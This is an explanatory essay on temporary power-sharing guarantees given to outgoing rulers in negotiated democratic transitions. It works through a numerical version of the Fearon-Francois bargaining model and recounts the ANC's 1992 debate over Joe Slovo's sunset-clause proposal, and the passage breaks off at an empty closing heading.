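# Temporary power-sharing guarantees to outgoing elites in negotiated transitions

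## Kinds of guarantee offered to departing rulers

In 1993 South Africa's white minority government, led by the National Party, agreed to the country's first election open to voters of every race in exchange for a place in the next government. The interim constitution (Republic of South Africa, 1993) entitled any party with at least 20 seats in the new National Assembly to a proportional number of cabinet posts, and any party with 80 seats to name a deputy president, who could serve until five years after the Assembly first met. A "sunset clause" also protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants, most of them white, from replacement (Albertus and Menaldo, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*).

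In a negotiated transition, rulers and opposition agree on a change of regime while neither has defeated the other. The outgoing elite consists of the rulers and the military officers, officials and wealthy allies who stand to lose power with them. A guarantee is a protection they are promised in exchange for consenting to the transfer. Power-sharing, the central guarantee in the South African deal, gives the losing side a fixed part in government or in control of state resources.

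### Why an undefeated ruler can ask for terms

A ruler loses all his bargaining power if his army deserts him. While he still commands it, he can offer the opposition an election sooner, and probably with fewer deaths, than it could get by overthrowing him.

Most rulers who gave up power in the late twentieth century had not been defeated outright. Huntington (1991), in *How Countries Democratize*, sorted thirty-five countries that democratised, or at least loosened authoritarian rule, between 1974 and 1990 by who brought the change about. Rulers took the lead in sixteen. In eleven, government and opposition acted together, which he called "transplacement"; his main examples are Poland, Czechoslovakia, Uruguay and South Korea. In six the regime collapsed or fell to its opponents, and in two, Grenada and Panama, foreign troops removed it. Huntington admits that the sorting is rough, and almost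 every case involved some bargaining.

He also describes how the two sides of a transplacement come to negotiate. The government loosens its control and loses some authority. The opposition grows and expects to win outright soon. The government then cracks down effectively enough to show the opposition that victory is not close. But the crackdown weakens its support at home, its standing abroad and unity among the rulers, and it would rather not repeat it. Each side now doubts that it would win an all-out confrontation, and a settlement looks less dangerous than further conflict. In Poland, the strikes of 1988 forced the communist government into talks with Solidarity, the independent trade union movement. Huntington quotes a commentator in the underground press who thought the same strikes were too weak to let Solidarity's leaders refuse. This process does not always lead to talks. In Chile,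 the security forces kept shooting demonstrators, the economy recovered, and General Augusto Pinochet's regime kept to the timetable for change that it had set in 1980.

The guarantees a departing ruler gets depend on how strong he still is, as the terms obtained by armies best illustrate. Military rulers almost always set the same two conditions for leaving, which Huntington calls "exit guarantees". Nobody was to prosecute or punish officers for what they had done in power, and civilians were to respect the army's autonomy, including its responsibility for national security, its control of the ministries concerned and often its own businesses. In Brazil and Peru, where officers ran the transition, civilian politicians had little choice but to agree. In Uruguay, where the two sides were more evenly matched, the officers had to modify their demands. The Greek and Argentine juntas, both fresh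 from military defeat, asked for the same assurances, but civilian leaders rejected them outright, and the officers who had run those regimes went to prison. Five countries are too few to settle the matter, and because losing a war disgraces a regime as well as weakening it, the comparison cannot separate the effect of lost strength from that of lost reputation.

Officers are easier to satisfy than other rulers. As Linz and Stepan observe in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, an officer corps sees itself as a permanent part of the state, with interests that outlast any one government, so it can give up the presidency and return to the barracks. Leaving power is harder for a ruling party, because its buildings, money and staff are difficult to separate from the state's. A personal dictator has no institution to return to. In Huntington's count, three of seven personal dictatorships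 ended in collapse or overthrow, compared with two of sixteen military regimes and one of eleven one-party states.

### What a guarantee can protect

Guarantees fall into four kinds according to what they shelter: the person, the post, a share in decisions, or property.

Protection of the person covers a ruler's life, liberty and freedom from trial. It usually takes the form of an amnesty, a law that bars prosecution or punishment for a class of past crimes. Immunity instead protects an individual or the holder of an office, and exile puts the ruler out of the new government's reach. Uruguay's military leaders demanded a guarantee against prosecution for human rights violations as a condition of handing over power.

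A guarantee of post lets people keep their jobs, ranks, commands and pensions after their patrons leave power. South Africa's sunset clause did this for much of the state workforce. Chile's guarantee was narrower. The constitution left by Pinochet's regime let the armed forces choose their own head, as Albertus and Menaldo (2014) note in *Dealing with Dictators*. These guarantees can protect far more people than an amnesty for a junta, which is probably a large part of their use, since a general who feels safe himself still needs the cooperation of the officers below him.

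A share in decisions can consist of cabinet places, reserved seats in the legislature or a veto. Polish negotiators fixed each side's portion of the legislative seats in advance, while Czechoslovak negotiators divided the cabinet. Some of these arrangements survive as authoritarian enclaves, institutions left by a dictatorship that limit elected government after the transition. The standard example is Chile's unelected senators for life. Such a share is valuable largely because it protects the other guarantees. A party with a veto, for example, can block a bill that would repeal an amnesty or break up an estate.

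Property guarantees cover land, companies and personal wealth, as well as the army's own businesses. They may work even if no clause mentions property. In South Africa, Albertus and Menaldo point to the federal structure: the old elite kept control of provinces such as the Western Cape and could use them to block redistribution by a majority-controlled national government. Other outgoing rulers secured assets before they left instead of relying on promises. Pinochet's government, for example, transferred property from other state agencies to the military.

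Rulers can be reassured without a guarantee. South Korea's governing party accepted a direct presidential election in 1987 on the assumption, according to Huntington, that at least two major opposition candidates would run. Two did and split the vote, and the government's candidate, Roh Tae Woo, won with less than half of it. He needed no promises, except possibly that the race would be open.

A holdover constitution, written under the old regime and still in force after the transition, can contain all four kinds of guarantee. Albertus and Menaldo found such constitutions in force at the start of 54 of the 113 democratic transitions they counted between 1875 and 2004.

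### Who could break it, what would stop them, when it ends

A guarantee such as an amnesty or a cabinet seat is worth little to the outgoing elite until they know who could break it, what would prevent that, and when and by whose decision it will end.

The most obvious party to break a guarantee is the one that made it, since it will soon hold power it lacked when it signed. It cannot bind itself to keep its promise later, which economists and political scientists call the commitment problem, and this alone can cause a deal to fail. Politicians who took no part in the bargain may be a greater threat. Democracy brings them into politics, and Albertus and Menaldo expect them to have the strongest urge to prosecute, once the transition is well in the past. The guaranteed side can also break the deal, as when officers who have secured their amnesty stage a coup anyway.

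Guarantees to departing rulers may rest on force or law. An army that could return to power deters a new government from breaking its promises. How strongly it does so depends on the coup value, which is what the old rulers could expect to gain by trying to retake power by force. The coup value tends to fall over time as officers retire and the public gets used to elections. Eventually the country reaches consolidation, the point at which the old rulers can no longer credibly threaten to return by force. Far-sighted rulers therefore try to use their strength while they still have it to write rules that may protect them after that point. These rules favour their allies in elections, make legislatures prone to deadlock and give the military veto powers.

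O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) observe in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* that a pact may run for a set term or only as long as the parties continue to consent. A sunset clause ends a guarantee on a set date, or after a set period, without a new decision. The five-year limit on South Africa's deputy presidents worked this way. Without such a clause, someone has to act to end the guarantee, and how long it lasts depends largely on whether the beneficiaries can block its repeal. Beneficiaries can also give up a guarantee themselves. Under South Africa's interim constitution, if a party entitled to cabinet posts declined to serve, its posts went to the other parties.

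When a guarantee ends matters to the new democracy as well as to the old rulers. Linz and Stepan distinguish a pact that imposes undemocratic limits for a short period around the first election from a consociational pact, which divides power among established groups by agreement. A consociational pact may contain nothing undemocratic at first, but it may shut new groups out of politics if the parties maintain it too long.

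### Pacts as a recipe, 1986 to 1991

The systematic study of these bargains grew out of meetings on Latin America and southern Europe that the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, held between 1979 and 1981. Schmitter later recalled in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that he and his fellow organiser Guillermo O'Donnell had found many books on how democracies work but almost nothing on how countries become democratic.

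O'Donnell and Schmitter centred their volume on the pact, which they defined as an explicit but not always public agreement among a select set of actors who redefine the rules for exercising power and guarantee one another's "vital interests". In what they call the military pact, the ruler restores basic rights and tolerates some public argument over policy. In return, moderate opponents agree not to use violence, press for power immediately or seek punishment for officers. A political pact comes later and binds party leaders, who share out offices and budgets, keep certain policies off the agenda and exclude outsiders from decisions. An economic pact would add employers and unions. They thought this the hardest to make effective, because dictatorships had often repressed the unions and professional associations whose leaders would have to ensure that their members complied.

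They regarded pacts as desirable where possible, though not necessary, and acknowledged that pacts "move the polity toward democracy by undemocratic means" because a few people from established groups settle matters among themselves and reduce what voters can decide. Every transition to political democracy they knew of had left the property rights of the bourgeoisie inviolable. They thought the army's existence, assets and hierarchy had to be nearly as safe, since soldiers under threat might cancel the transition. They therefore advised parties of the left that the only realistic course was to accept both limits and hope for better opportunities later. Democrats could still improve the terms by refusing to sign too early and holding out together until the regime dropped inherently undemocratic restrictions.

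The evidence for this was slim, and O'Donnell and Schmitter said that they had no theory to test. They noted that Costa Rica was the only Latin American democracy without a pact to have avoided a return to authoritarian rule, while the pacts in Venezuela and Colombia had held but caused serious social harm. Later events have weakened the comparison. They thought Argentina, which made its transition without a pact, had poor prospects compared with southern Europe, yet it has had elected governments since 1983. Albertus and Menaldo now list Venezuela among the countries sliding towards authoritarianism.

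Adam Przeworski, who wrote a chapter for the same project, treated democracy in an early working paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, as a system that processes and ends conflicts between groups while openly accepting conflicting interests as a permanent feature of politics. His chapter made uncertainty the defining feature of democracy. O'Donnell and Schmitter found this misleading, because existing democracies leave some things uncertain, such as who will win office, and make others fairly secure, such as private property. Much of the dispute over guarantees is about how many outcomes negotiators can settle in advance before the election decides too little. Albertus and Menaldo cite Przeworski's 1991 work, along with O'Donnell and Schmitter's, for showing how armies that had supported dictatorship skewed the terms of transition in their own favour and then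 kept the resources and autonomy to defend those terms. An opposition negotiating a transition therefore has reason to examine closely what the army will still control ten years later.

In a series of numbered instructions, Huntington advised reformers inside a regime to make changes through its own procedures, reassure hard-liners with symbolic concessions, and encourage a moderate opposition party that the army could accept as an alternative government. He advised opponents trying to topple a regime to cultivate generals, because they need only the generals' unwillingness to defend it. In negotiations, he saw the exchange of guarantees as central to almost every settlement, because it assures each side that it will not lose everything. He also noticed that negotiators come to depend on each other, because extremists on both sides gain if the talks fail. Each leader therefore has an interest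 in helping the other control his radicals.

By the end of the 1990s, scholars had lost some of this confidence. Geddes (1999) reviewed the research in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years* and found strong evidence that democracy is likelier in more developed countries and that regimes of all kinds are likelier to change during economic downturns. Very few of the field's other arguments had such strong support. According to Albertus and Menaldo, she particularly doubted that pacts explained most transitions, because she thought nobody could enforce them once democracy had begun.

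## Why promises to departing rulers are hard to believe

A ruler who gives up office in exchange for a promise loses most of his means of punishing anyone who breaks it. Geddes doubted pacts for this reason, though she thought that amnesties and similar guarantees might well have hastened some transitions. An army could still hold a new government to an amnesty if it could credibly threaten violence, but its ability to do so depended on its condition at the time, whether or not anyone had signed an amnesty. Former ruling parties and cliques were in a weaker position, because popular support was their only real resource out of office.

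Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, analysed how the threat of punishment can prevent a negotiated transition. A regime and its opponents may both prefer a peaceful change to a violent one, but no court enforces a political pact, and a new government may punish the old ruler once it has power. If he expects that, he has reason to stay, and the peaceful transition never happens. Asylum abroad helps only if the host country keeps its word, which it may also have an incentive to break. Sutter thought that military governments could escape this dilemma because soldiers can hand over the government and still return by force, and a new government that knows this will keep its side of the deal.

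Minority groups can face the same problem. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that a minority group may do better to fight for autonomy now than to accept a power-sharing constitution, if it expects to grow weaker and the constitution cannot protect it later. Albertus and Menaldo compare departing rulers to such groups, though they think rulers can often solve the problem.

### The elite's promise and the opposition's promise

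The best-known economic theory of democratisation concerns promises made by rulers rather than promises made to them. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2001) describes a country where a rich elite rules and the poor can threaten revolution, especially in recessions, when they have less to lose. The elite tries to buy the poor off with redistribution, but the danger is often temporary, and the poor know that the payments may stop when it has passed. If the poor reject the offer, the elite extends the vote, which puts poorer voters in charge of future taxes and so makes future redistribution believable. As Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) put it, political institutions regulate who will hold power in the future as well as who benefits today. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) applied the same reasoning to economic reform in its background paper for the economics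 prize that the two shared with Simon Johnson. It argued that an elite's promise to adopt better institutions is often not credible, because the elite will have an incentive to go back on it.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider broken promises after democratisation. The poor would like to commit to low taxes so that the rich have no reason to stage a coup, but may be unable to. Very unequal countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship. But the new government in this theory can do only limited damage to the old elite, because Acemoglu and Robinson consider only taxes that take the same proportion of everyone's income.

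Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, drop that restriction and let the new government tax the old elite at a special rate, seize its property or prosecute its members. The government will then take as much as it can without provoking a coup. If the elite expects to end up worse off than under continued dictatorship, it will prefer to repress a rebellion rather than hold elections. The elite in this model faces a small, constant risk of revolution, rather than the overwhelming but temporary threat of a popular uprising in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. It considers giving up power only because democracy would give the country more to share out, partly by ending that risk.

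### Why the military refuses a full handover

The model has two players, the military and the opposition. In each period the state yields a "pie" of revenue and policy benefits, whose size is set at 1. Five numbers describe the situation:

- *d*, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of pie in the next period.
- *S* is the chance that a military regime survives a period without a successful revolution. A revolution finishes the military as a political force.
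- *b* is the size of the pie in every period after a revolution, which is less than 1 because revolutions are destructive.
- *p* is the military's coup strength after it leaves office. A coup succeeds with probability *p* times *S*, so the army is less likely to regain power than it was to keep it.
- *r* is persistence, the chance that the military keeps its coup strength for another period. Otherwise democracy consolidates, and *p* falls to zero for good.

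Fearon and Francois use symbols. The values used here, *d* = 0.9, *S* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5, *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.9, are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real country. Owning the whole pie forever would be worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 10.

Under dictatorship the military takes the whole pie in each period that it survives. It has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the first period, a 64 per cent chance of surviving two, and so on, so its expected discounted payoff is *S*/(1 − *dS*) = 0.8/0.28, or about 2.86. The opposition gets nothing until a revolution succeeds and half a pie in every period from then on, so its expected discounted payoff is about 3.57. Together they have 6.43 out of a possible 10, and they lose the rest because of the risk of a destructive revolution.

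A modest promise would therefore be enough if the military believed it. A guaranteed 29 per cent of the pie in every period would be worth as much to the military as dictatorship and would leave the opposition with 7.14, twice what it can expect now.

Suppose that the military instead holds free elections and hands over everything. In each period the opposition offers it a payment, and the military either accepts or attempts a coup. If the coup succeeds, the military regains its old position, worth 2.86. If it fails, the military gets nothing from then on. A coup is therefore worth *p* times 2.86, or 2.0, and the opposition has no reason to pay more than that. It will offer about 0.38 of the pie per period, which is worth 2.0 to the military after allowing for the chance that consolidation will end the payments. The military stays in power because that is worth 2.86.

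Raising *p* to 0.99 does not help, because a coup is then worth 2.83, still less than 2.86. Fearon and Francois prove that the military refuses whenever *p* is below 1, even if its strength never declines again after the first small loss. Sutter had assumed that a new government either keeps the whole deal or breaks all of it, which gives the military a clear occasion to return. Fearon and Francois answer that a government able to make small adjustments can avoid creating such an occasion, by reducing the military's share only until a coup is just short of worth attempting.

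### Keeping a share

In this version, the military keeps direct control of a share *a* of the pie when it allows elections, so it continues to staff certain offices and run certain businesses. If the opposition refuses to take part, the dictatorship continues. If it accepts, each side controls its own part and may hand some of it to the other, but neither can take more without a fight. The military can start that fight by staging a coup, and the opposition can start it with the same odds if it decides to "walk out" of the arrangement.

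When *p* = 0.7, a fight is worth 6.2 to the opposition, so it will accept any arrangement that gives it at least that much. The military wins with probability 0.56, in which case the opposition gets nothing in that period and returns to life under dictatorship. This outcome adds 1.8 to the opposition's expected value. The military loses with probability 0.44, and the opposition then has the whole pie forever, which adds 4.4.

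The military can ask for the remaining 3.8. Its share lasts only until consolidation, which takes ten periods on average, so a share *a* is worth *a*/(1 − *dr*), or *a*/0.19. The military therefore needs about 72 per cent of the pie to reach 3.8. It agrees to hold elections because 3.8 is more than 2.86, and the opposition agrees because it gets 6.2 instead of 3.57. About 1.5 of the opposition's 6.2 comes from its 28 per cent of the pie during the power-sharing period, and the rest comes from the prospect of having the whole pie after consolidation.

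| | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Military's value from staying in power | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Military's value from a coup after leaving | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| Opposition's value from a fight | 6.20 | 7.29 |
| Most the military can get by sharing power | 3.80 | 2.71 |
| Outcome | Military keeps 0.72 and allows elections | No deal |

The army is equally strong in both versions of the handover, but it gets 2.0 if it hands over all power and 3.8 if it keeps a share, because keeping a share changes who has to start the fight. After a full handover, the army must risk a coup to recover what it is losing, whereas if it has kept a share, the opposition must risk a war to take that share away.

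When *p* is 0.5, the opposition is so likely to win a fight that it demands 7.29. That leaves the military at most 2.71, so it stays in power. The outcome changes when *p* is about 0.53. Persistence also matters, because if *r* were below about 0.72, even the entire pie would not last long enough to compensate the military for leaving.

In the model, a more destructive revolution makes a deal easier because it makes the opposition more cautious. If the opposition fought and lost, the country would return to dictatorship and the risk of a ruinous revolution. The destructiveness does not affect the military, which gets nothing after a revolution in any case. If revolutions destroyed nothing, there would be no deal at any *p* below 1. A population readier to rebel also makes a deal easier. Reducing the regime's survival chance from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the coup strength needed for a deal from 0.53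 to 0.43, because the value of dictatorship to the military falls by more than the opposition's bargaining power rises.

Fearon and Francois also use coup strength to explain why personal dictators, who have no institution to fall back on, seldom leave in this way. All seven of their example transitions under a holdover constitution were from military or single-party rule, while five of their seven examples without one were from personal rule. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

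### Early warnings and outside aid

In the version described so far, consolidation always comes without warning and the military never attempts a coup. Fearon and Francois then let both sides sometimes see consolidation coming one period ahead, for instance from an election result or divisions in the army. A military that sees this warning attempts a coup at once, since it will have nothing if it waits. Fearon and Francois interpret Myanmar's February 2021 coup this way. It followed a landslide for the governing party, which won even in military strongholds.

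With these numbers, the possibility of a warning before consolidation hurts the military. Suppose that half of all consolidations give notice. Half of the power-sharing arrangements then end in a coup attempt, and about 28 per cent end in a new dictatorship. The risk of conflict reduces the total value to be divided from 10 to about 9.6. The opposition still needs 6.2 to stay in, so the military bears the whole loss. Its value falls from 3.8 to 3.4 and its share from 0.72 to 0.56, and the coup strength needed for a deal rises from 0.53 to 0.59. An army with *p* of 0.55, which would have allowed elections without the prospect of warnings, will therefore refuse them. An exceptionally strong army that could have claimed the entire pie anyway benefits from warnings, because the opposition has some surplus to lose and the military gains an extra chance to save itself. Warnings also make a deal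 possible when consolidation is likely to come sooner, with *r* as low as about 0.62.

Fearon and Francois think that the opposition might sometimes be able to stop the army from acting on a warning with a single extra payment. In the example it could not, because the coup is worth 2.0, the total available to divide in that period is only 1, and the army would not believe a promise to pay the difference later. They conclude that a gradual loss of military power is much safer than a sudden one that everybody can foresee.

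Foreign governments can change the military's decision by enlarging the pie through aid, trade or investment. Suppose they make it a tenth larger for as long as the country is at least partly democratic. This would not improve the military's deal under a full handover. A coup would end the aid, so a coup would still be worth 2.0 to the military, and the opposition would still offer no more than that and keep all the aid. Under power-sharing, some of the benefit reaches the military. In the case with *p* = 0.5, its best possible deal rises from 2.71 to 2.99, which is more than dictatorship offers, so it allows elections. Enlarging the pie by just over 5 per cent would be enough. Fearon and Francois stress that the aid must be conditional. If the same money also went to dictatorships, it would raise the value of both options and leave the decision unchanged.

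They also claim that aid could tempt a regime that faces no risk of revolution. That is true in the model, but the conditions are demanding. If aid made the pie one-tenth larger, the military would need a *p* of at least 0.91 and an *r* of about 0.99, meaning it would expect to share power for some ninety periods. If aid doubled the pie, a *p* of 0.5 and an *r* of 0.89 would be enough.

### Assumptions behind the result

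The most important assumption is that the opposition cannot reduce the military's share without a fight. Fearon and Francois think such a share is easy to arrange, because the military controls the entire state before the deal and decides what to hand over. They argue that in Myanmar the army kept the offices that ran local administration, the jade trade in the border areas and, through relatives and friends, much of the modern economy. But a government might reduce such holdings gradually, with a new licensing rule one year and a transfer of officials the next. In 2018, Myanmar's army accepted a formal transfer of the local administration towards civilian control. If many such steps are possible, the opposition can reduce the military's share much as it would have reduced payments to the military after a full handover, and the objection that Fearon and Francois raise against Sutter also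 applies to the model's solution.

The damage a coup does matters almost as much. For simplicity, a coup attempt after the transition does no damage in the model. One passage gives the opposition only the reduced pie *b* after a failed coup, but the formulas give it the whole pie, and the figures above follow the formulas. If a failed coup were as destructive as a revolution, a fight would be worth 4.3 to the opposition at *p* = 0.5 instead of 7.29, and the deal that had been impossible would be possible again. Real coups can be very destructive, as in Myanmar, where one led to a civil war, so the model probably makes power-sharing look harder to reach than it is.

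The model may also overstate what the old rulers have to fear. In it, they get nothing once democracy consolidates, because no one can credibly promise them more. Geddes, writing in the late 1990s, found that no democratic government had prosecuted more than a few people for crimes under the previous regime, and that most had prosecuted nobody, with or without an amnesty. A ruler who knew that record might have accepted a promise that nobody could enforce. He would have less reason to do so now, because prosecutions of former autocratic elites have become more common, as Albertus and Menaldo note.

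Treating the military as a single player leaves out the danger a dictator faces from other officers. Fearon and Francois cite work by Alexandre Debs, who argues that a military dictator may choose democracy because he expects to be safer under it than under the next dictator. Staying in power is worth less to such a dictator than the model implies, so he might accept worse terms.

The model covers rulers who expect to lose elections. Several studies that Fearon and Francois cite find that rulers whose party is strong enough to compete are more willing to risk a transition. But a party that expects to win only some seats still has to worry that the winners will use the government to change the rules.

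### Whether written guarantees bind

In Fearon and Francois's model, a constitution has no force of its own. An elected government can denounce the old rulers' constitution or proclaim a new one, but this changes nothing unless the military gives way or a fight breaks out. Their best evidence comes from Myanmar, where a constitution written under military rule barred the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi from the presidency. After her party won the 2015 election, it created a post for her above the president. The generals signaled that a coup was possible but then tolerated the change.

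Yet rulers keep writing such constitutions. Albertus and Menaldo see these documents as a way to ease the commitment problem, but Fearon and Francois say the two do not directly address how this could work. They acknowledge in a footnote that Albertus and Menaldo sometimes mention the difficulty of coordinating on new rules. But Albertus and Menaldo's *Dealing with Dictators* gives four reasons why holdover constitutions last, some of which are more consistent with the model than others.

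One obstacle to replacing a holdover constitution is the difficulty of assembling a coalition. People who dislike a constitution may agree on little else, and it may be too hard to bring enough of them together to replace it. Fearon and Francois's model cannot capture this because it treats the opposition as a single player. Myanmar is also a poor place to look for it, since one party had won three-quarters of the elected seats. The obstacle should be much greater where several parties share the vote. Albertus and Menaldo expect holdover constitutions to encourage such divided votes through proportional representation, which helps small conservative parties win seats.

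Albertus and Menaldo also see the text as a focal point, which lets people coordinate without consulting one another. Officers and allied elites who read the same clause will recognise the same breach and can resist it together. This works only if they still have some means of resisting, so the text can supplement the threat of force but not replace it. It may also make Sutter's assumption that a deal is either kept or broken more realistic, because a government will find it harder to cut back written protections unnoticed. Myanmar's generals, however, noticed the breach at once and decided that it was not worth a coup.

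Two other reasons could lead a government to honor an unpopular immunity clause even if the army were harmless. Ignoring the clause invites doubt about the government's other laws, and may alarm groups that have no connection with the old regime. These reasons are weaker if the public regards the constitution as something the dictators imposed, and they offer no protection against a government that finds a loophole or repeals the clause lawfully. Myanmar's ruling party used a loophole and afterwards tried to amend the constitution through the prescribed procedure. That might reflect concern for legality, but Fearon and Francois think that fear of a coup explains it. Myanmar alone cannot settle the question, because its army held both a legal veto and armed force.

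Former elites can also use their constitutional advantages to gain others. They can redraw electoral districts, press early for policies that widen inequality, and spend the proceeds on lobbying, parties and newspapers. Albertus and Menaldo's argument here is close to Fearon and Francois's model, since the old elite ends up holding resources that an elected government cannot easily take. But these resources are civilian, and the elite may keep them after the army is no longer strong enough to stage a coup. In the model, the opposition gets everything at that point.

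Albertus and Menaldo also argue that strength alone doesn't explain which rulers are safe after leaving office. Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Hastings Banda in Malawi were powerful dictators who left no constitution behind and were punished. B. J. Habibie in Indonesia and Mátyás Szűrös in Hungary were weak leaders who left under holdover constitutions and were safe. All four cases could still fit Fearon and Francois's model, in which the strength that matters is what the old elite keeps after the transition. A ruler who dominated his country in office may have none soon after leaving.

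A better test would be a country whose army can no longer threaten a coup but whose old guarantees are still in force. Fearon and Francois would expect the guarantees to lapse there, while Albertus and Menaldo would expect some to survive. Geddes offered another explanation for why some survive. She thought departing regimes had locked in their policies only where many citizens benefited from them, and that even Pinochet's rules in Chile depended on about a third of voters continuing to support conservative parties.

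## The ANC's 1992 argument over temporary power-sharing

The opposition has to be willing to make a promise before departing rulers can decide whether to believe it. In the last months of 1992, South Africa's opposition argued, largely in public, over whether to make one.

The African National Congress (ANC), led by Nelson Mandela, had been negotiating with President F. W. de Klerk's National Party government since December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). The talks deadlocked in May 1992. According to South African History Online, the ANC withdrew a compromise it had proposed in the closing moments and began a mass action campaign of strikes and demonstrations. According to Time, political violence killed more than 3,000 people that year. On 26 September Mandela and de Klerk signed a *Record of Understanding* as a basis for resuming talks, but they still disagreed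 about what the talks should produce. In October, according to Southern Africa Report (1992), de Klerk was demanding permanent power-sharing.

### Slovo's proposal

Joe Slovo's *Negotiations: What room for compromise?* (1992) proposed temporarily sharing power with the white establishment, which had long thought him sinister. Slovo was chairman of the South African Communist Party (SACP), an ally of the ANC, and a former chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing. The paper appeared in the SACP's journal, *The African Communist*, and some ANC militants called his ideas "monstrous".

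His premise was that the government could no longer rule in the old way, but that the ANC was not "dealing with a defeated enemy" and had no realistic prospect of seizing power soon. Jeremy Cronin, another SACP leader, explained why in more detail that year. Some in the ANC alliance hoped to repeat the mass protests that had brought down East Germany's government in 1989. In *The Boat, the Tap and the Leipzig Way*, Cronin answered that those protests had succeeded because Moscow would no longer send troops to save its allies. South Africa's army and police, he argued, were still fairly cohesive and under white command, and few units were likely to change sides. Settlements in Angola and Namibia had also relieved the pressure on the army. He thought ordinary South Africans almost certainly held more guns than ever, yet were further from a successful uprising than three or four years earlier.

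Slovo argued that if neither side could force the other to surrender, compromise was inevitable, and the ANC needed a test for deciding which compromises to accept. His test was whether a concession would permanently block the way to non-racial democracy. Compulsory power-sharing could pass this test only if it had a fixed term, which is why he attached so much importance to the sunset clause.

*Winning democracy in South Africa* (Dixon, 1992) quotes Slovo's two most controversial proposals. The first was that the constitution should require power-sharing for a fixed number of years, with cabinet posts in proportion to votes and decision-making rules that would not paralyse the government. The second was that the ANC's plans for the civil service, police and army should respect existing contracts, offer compensation for retirement, or both. In an interview for *ANC radical softens his line*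 (Carlin, 1992), Slovo said power-sharing might last three to five years, starting after the final constitution was adopted. He also said the ANC should accept that there would be an amnesty, because he knew of no settlement that had avoided the question.

Slovo expected the ANC to win the first election easily. But he told Carlin that even with 70 per cent of the vote, it would gain office without controlling the state. The same judges, soldiers, police officers and civil servants would be at work the next day. He thought most of them were racists by upbringing but had little interest in politics and mainly worried about keeping their jobs and pensions. If the ANC reassured them, the committed opponents of majority rule would find fewer recruits for sabotage or a coup. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* adds that the ANC had no civil service ready to take over, so it would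 need the existing one for some time in any case.

Slovo wanted the guarantee to win the army's consent to elections, and he hoped it would also weaken the army's ability to return to power. In Fearon and Francois's terms, he wanted to lower *p*, the army's coup strength, which is fixed in their model until democracy consolidates. An officer with a secure pension has more to lose by joining a coup. If the plan worked, however, officials would also be less able to punish the ANC for breaking its promise, so their pensions would depend more on its need for their skills and its respect for the law.

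### The objections

Pallo Jordan, the ANC's director of information and a member of its National Working Committee, wrote the most prominent reply, *The strategic debate in the ANC* (Jordan 1992), in November. He was not a communist and had often criticised the SACP's influence in the ANC. Dixon quotes his criticisms of both Slovo's paper and the policy document that grew out of it.

Jordan objected first to what the proposals would do to the ANC itself. He accused their supporters of "deep seated pessimism" and of an "unwarranted elevation of negotiations to the ANC's primary strategy". He argued that they were seeking common ground with the enemy whatever the consequences, when they should have been strengthening ordinary people as "the agency of their own liberation". He did not oppose negotiation itself.

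Jordan's second objection concerned the army, police and civil service. He argued that if the ANC guaranteed their positions, it would be "building its own funeral pyre", because such "fifth columnists" were the gravest danger to a new democracy. He claimed that every repressive force democrats had ever treated gently had kept its power to do harm and "taken courage from such leniency". Slovo agreed that these officials could destroy the new government, but he thought job security would remove their motive for sabotage. Jordan thought it would leave them the means and encourage them to use it.

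Jordan also opposed a compulsory coalition, and on this he disagreed with de Klerk as much as with Slovo. He accepted that the ANC might choose to form a coalition, but he thought a constitution forcing it to do so would deny South Africans self-determination from the start.

Sam Shilowa had been deputy general secretary of COSATU, the trade union federation allied to the ANC, since July 1991 (*Of dialogue, compromise, space and other things*, South African Labour Bulletin, 2006). In *Negotiations: what room for compromise?*, a response to Slovo's paper, he argued against compromising on issues for the sake of the government. Slovo would have denied doing so, having told Carlin that his motive was "purely selfish" and that he was not trying to calm white fears as a moral duty.

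Others objected to the way leaders were making the decision. Noakes, in *Which way to a democratic South Africa?*, quotes Winnie Mandela, who suspected that people had not made their sacrifices for a deal "between the elite of the oppressed and the oppressors". She was not against negotiating, but she thought the leaders were not taking the masses along with them. O'Donnell and Schmitter had conceded much the same about pacts in general. Cronin shared some of this unease, even though he thought insurrection unrealistic. He criticised leaders who turned mass action on and off like a tap whenever talks stalled, because people would be less willing to respond each time. He also warned that the two sides agreed only on leaving the existing system, and that if the ANC thought they agreed on more, it would end up with a new constitution that protected the old privileges.

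Communists were on both sides of the dispute. Hamill's *The SACP since 1990* lists the communists Harry Gwala and Blade Nzimande among Slovo's opponents, alongside Jordan and Winnie Mandela. Hamill thinks most of the critics exaggerated and ignored the limits Slovo had set. Cronin complained at the time that they struck militant poses without proposing a realistic alternative. That criticism seems fair to those who wanted to hold out for surrender, but less fair to Jordan's prediction about the army, which could have been right even if he had no better plan.

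### Slovo's replies

In a late November interview with the weekly *New Nation*, which Dixon reprinted in abridged form, Slovo said his critics had distorted his paper. He rejected permanent power-sharing unconditionally. The ANC had already accepted a government of national unity to govern while an elected assembly wrote the final constitution, and he was suggesting only that this government continue for a limited time afterwards.

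Slovo proposed that parties hold cabinet posts in proportion to their support, with the majority party setting the government's direction and minority parties unable to paralyse it. He had compared this arrangement with Churchill's wartime government when speaking to Carlin. The proposal did not meet Jordan's objection to a compulsory coalition. But a coalition that the ANC could dissolve at will would have given the National Party little security, which may be why Slovo wanted the constitution to require one.

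He conceded that minority parties might use their cabinet posts for sabotage, and agreed that it would be foolhardy to expect a place in government to be enough to contain them. The ANC would still need an organised public behind it. His measures were meant to separate some people on the other side from the hard-line right.

Slovo told those who wanted to wait until the government was weaker that nobody could be sure the ANC would be stronger in two years. The economy was deteriorating quickly, the new government would inherit what was left of it, and people might tire of mobilising. He believed that an elected government with an ANC majority would itself shift the balance of power, so it was better to take office soon and continue the struggle from there.

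### From paper to policy

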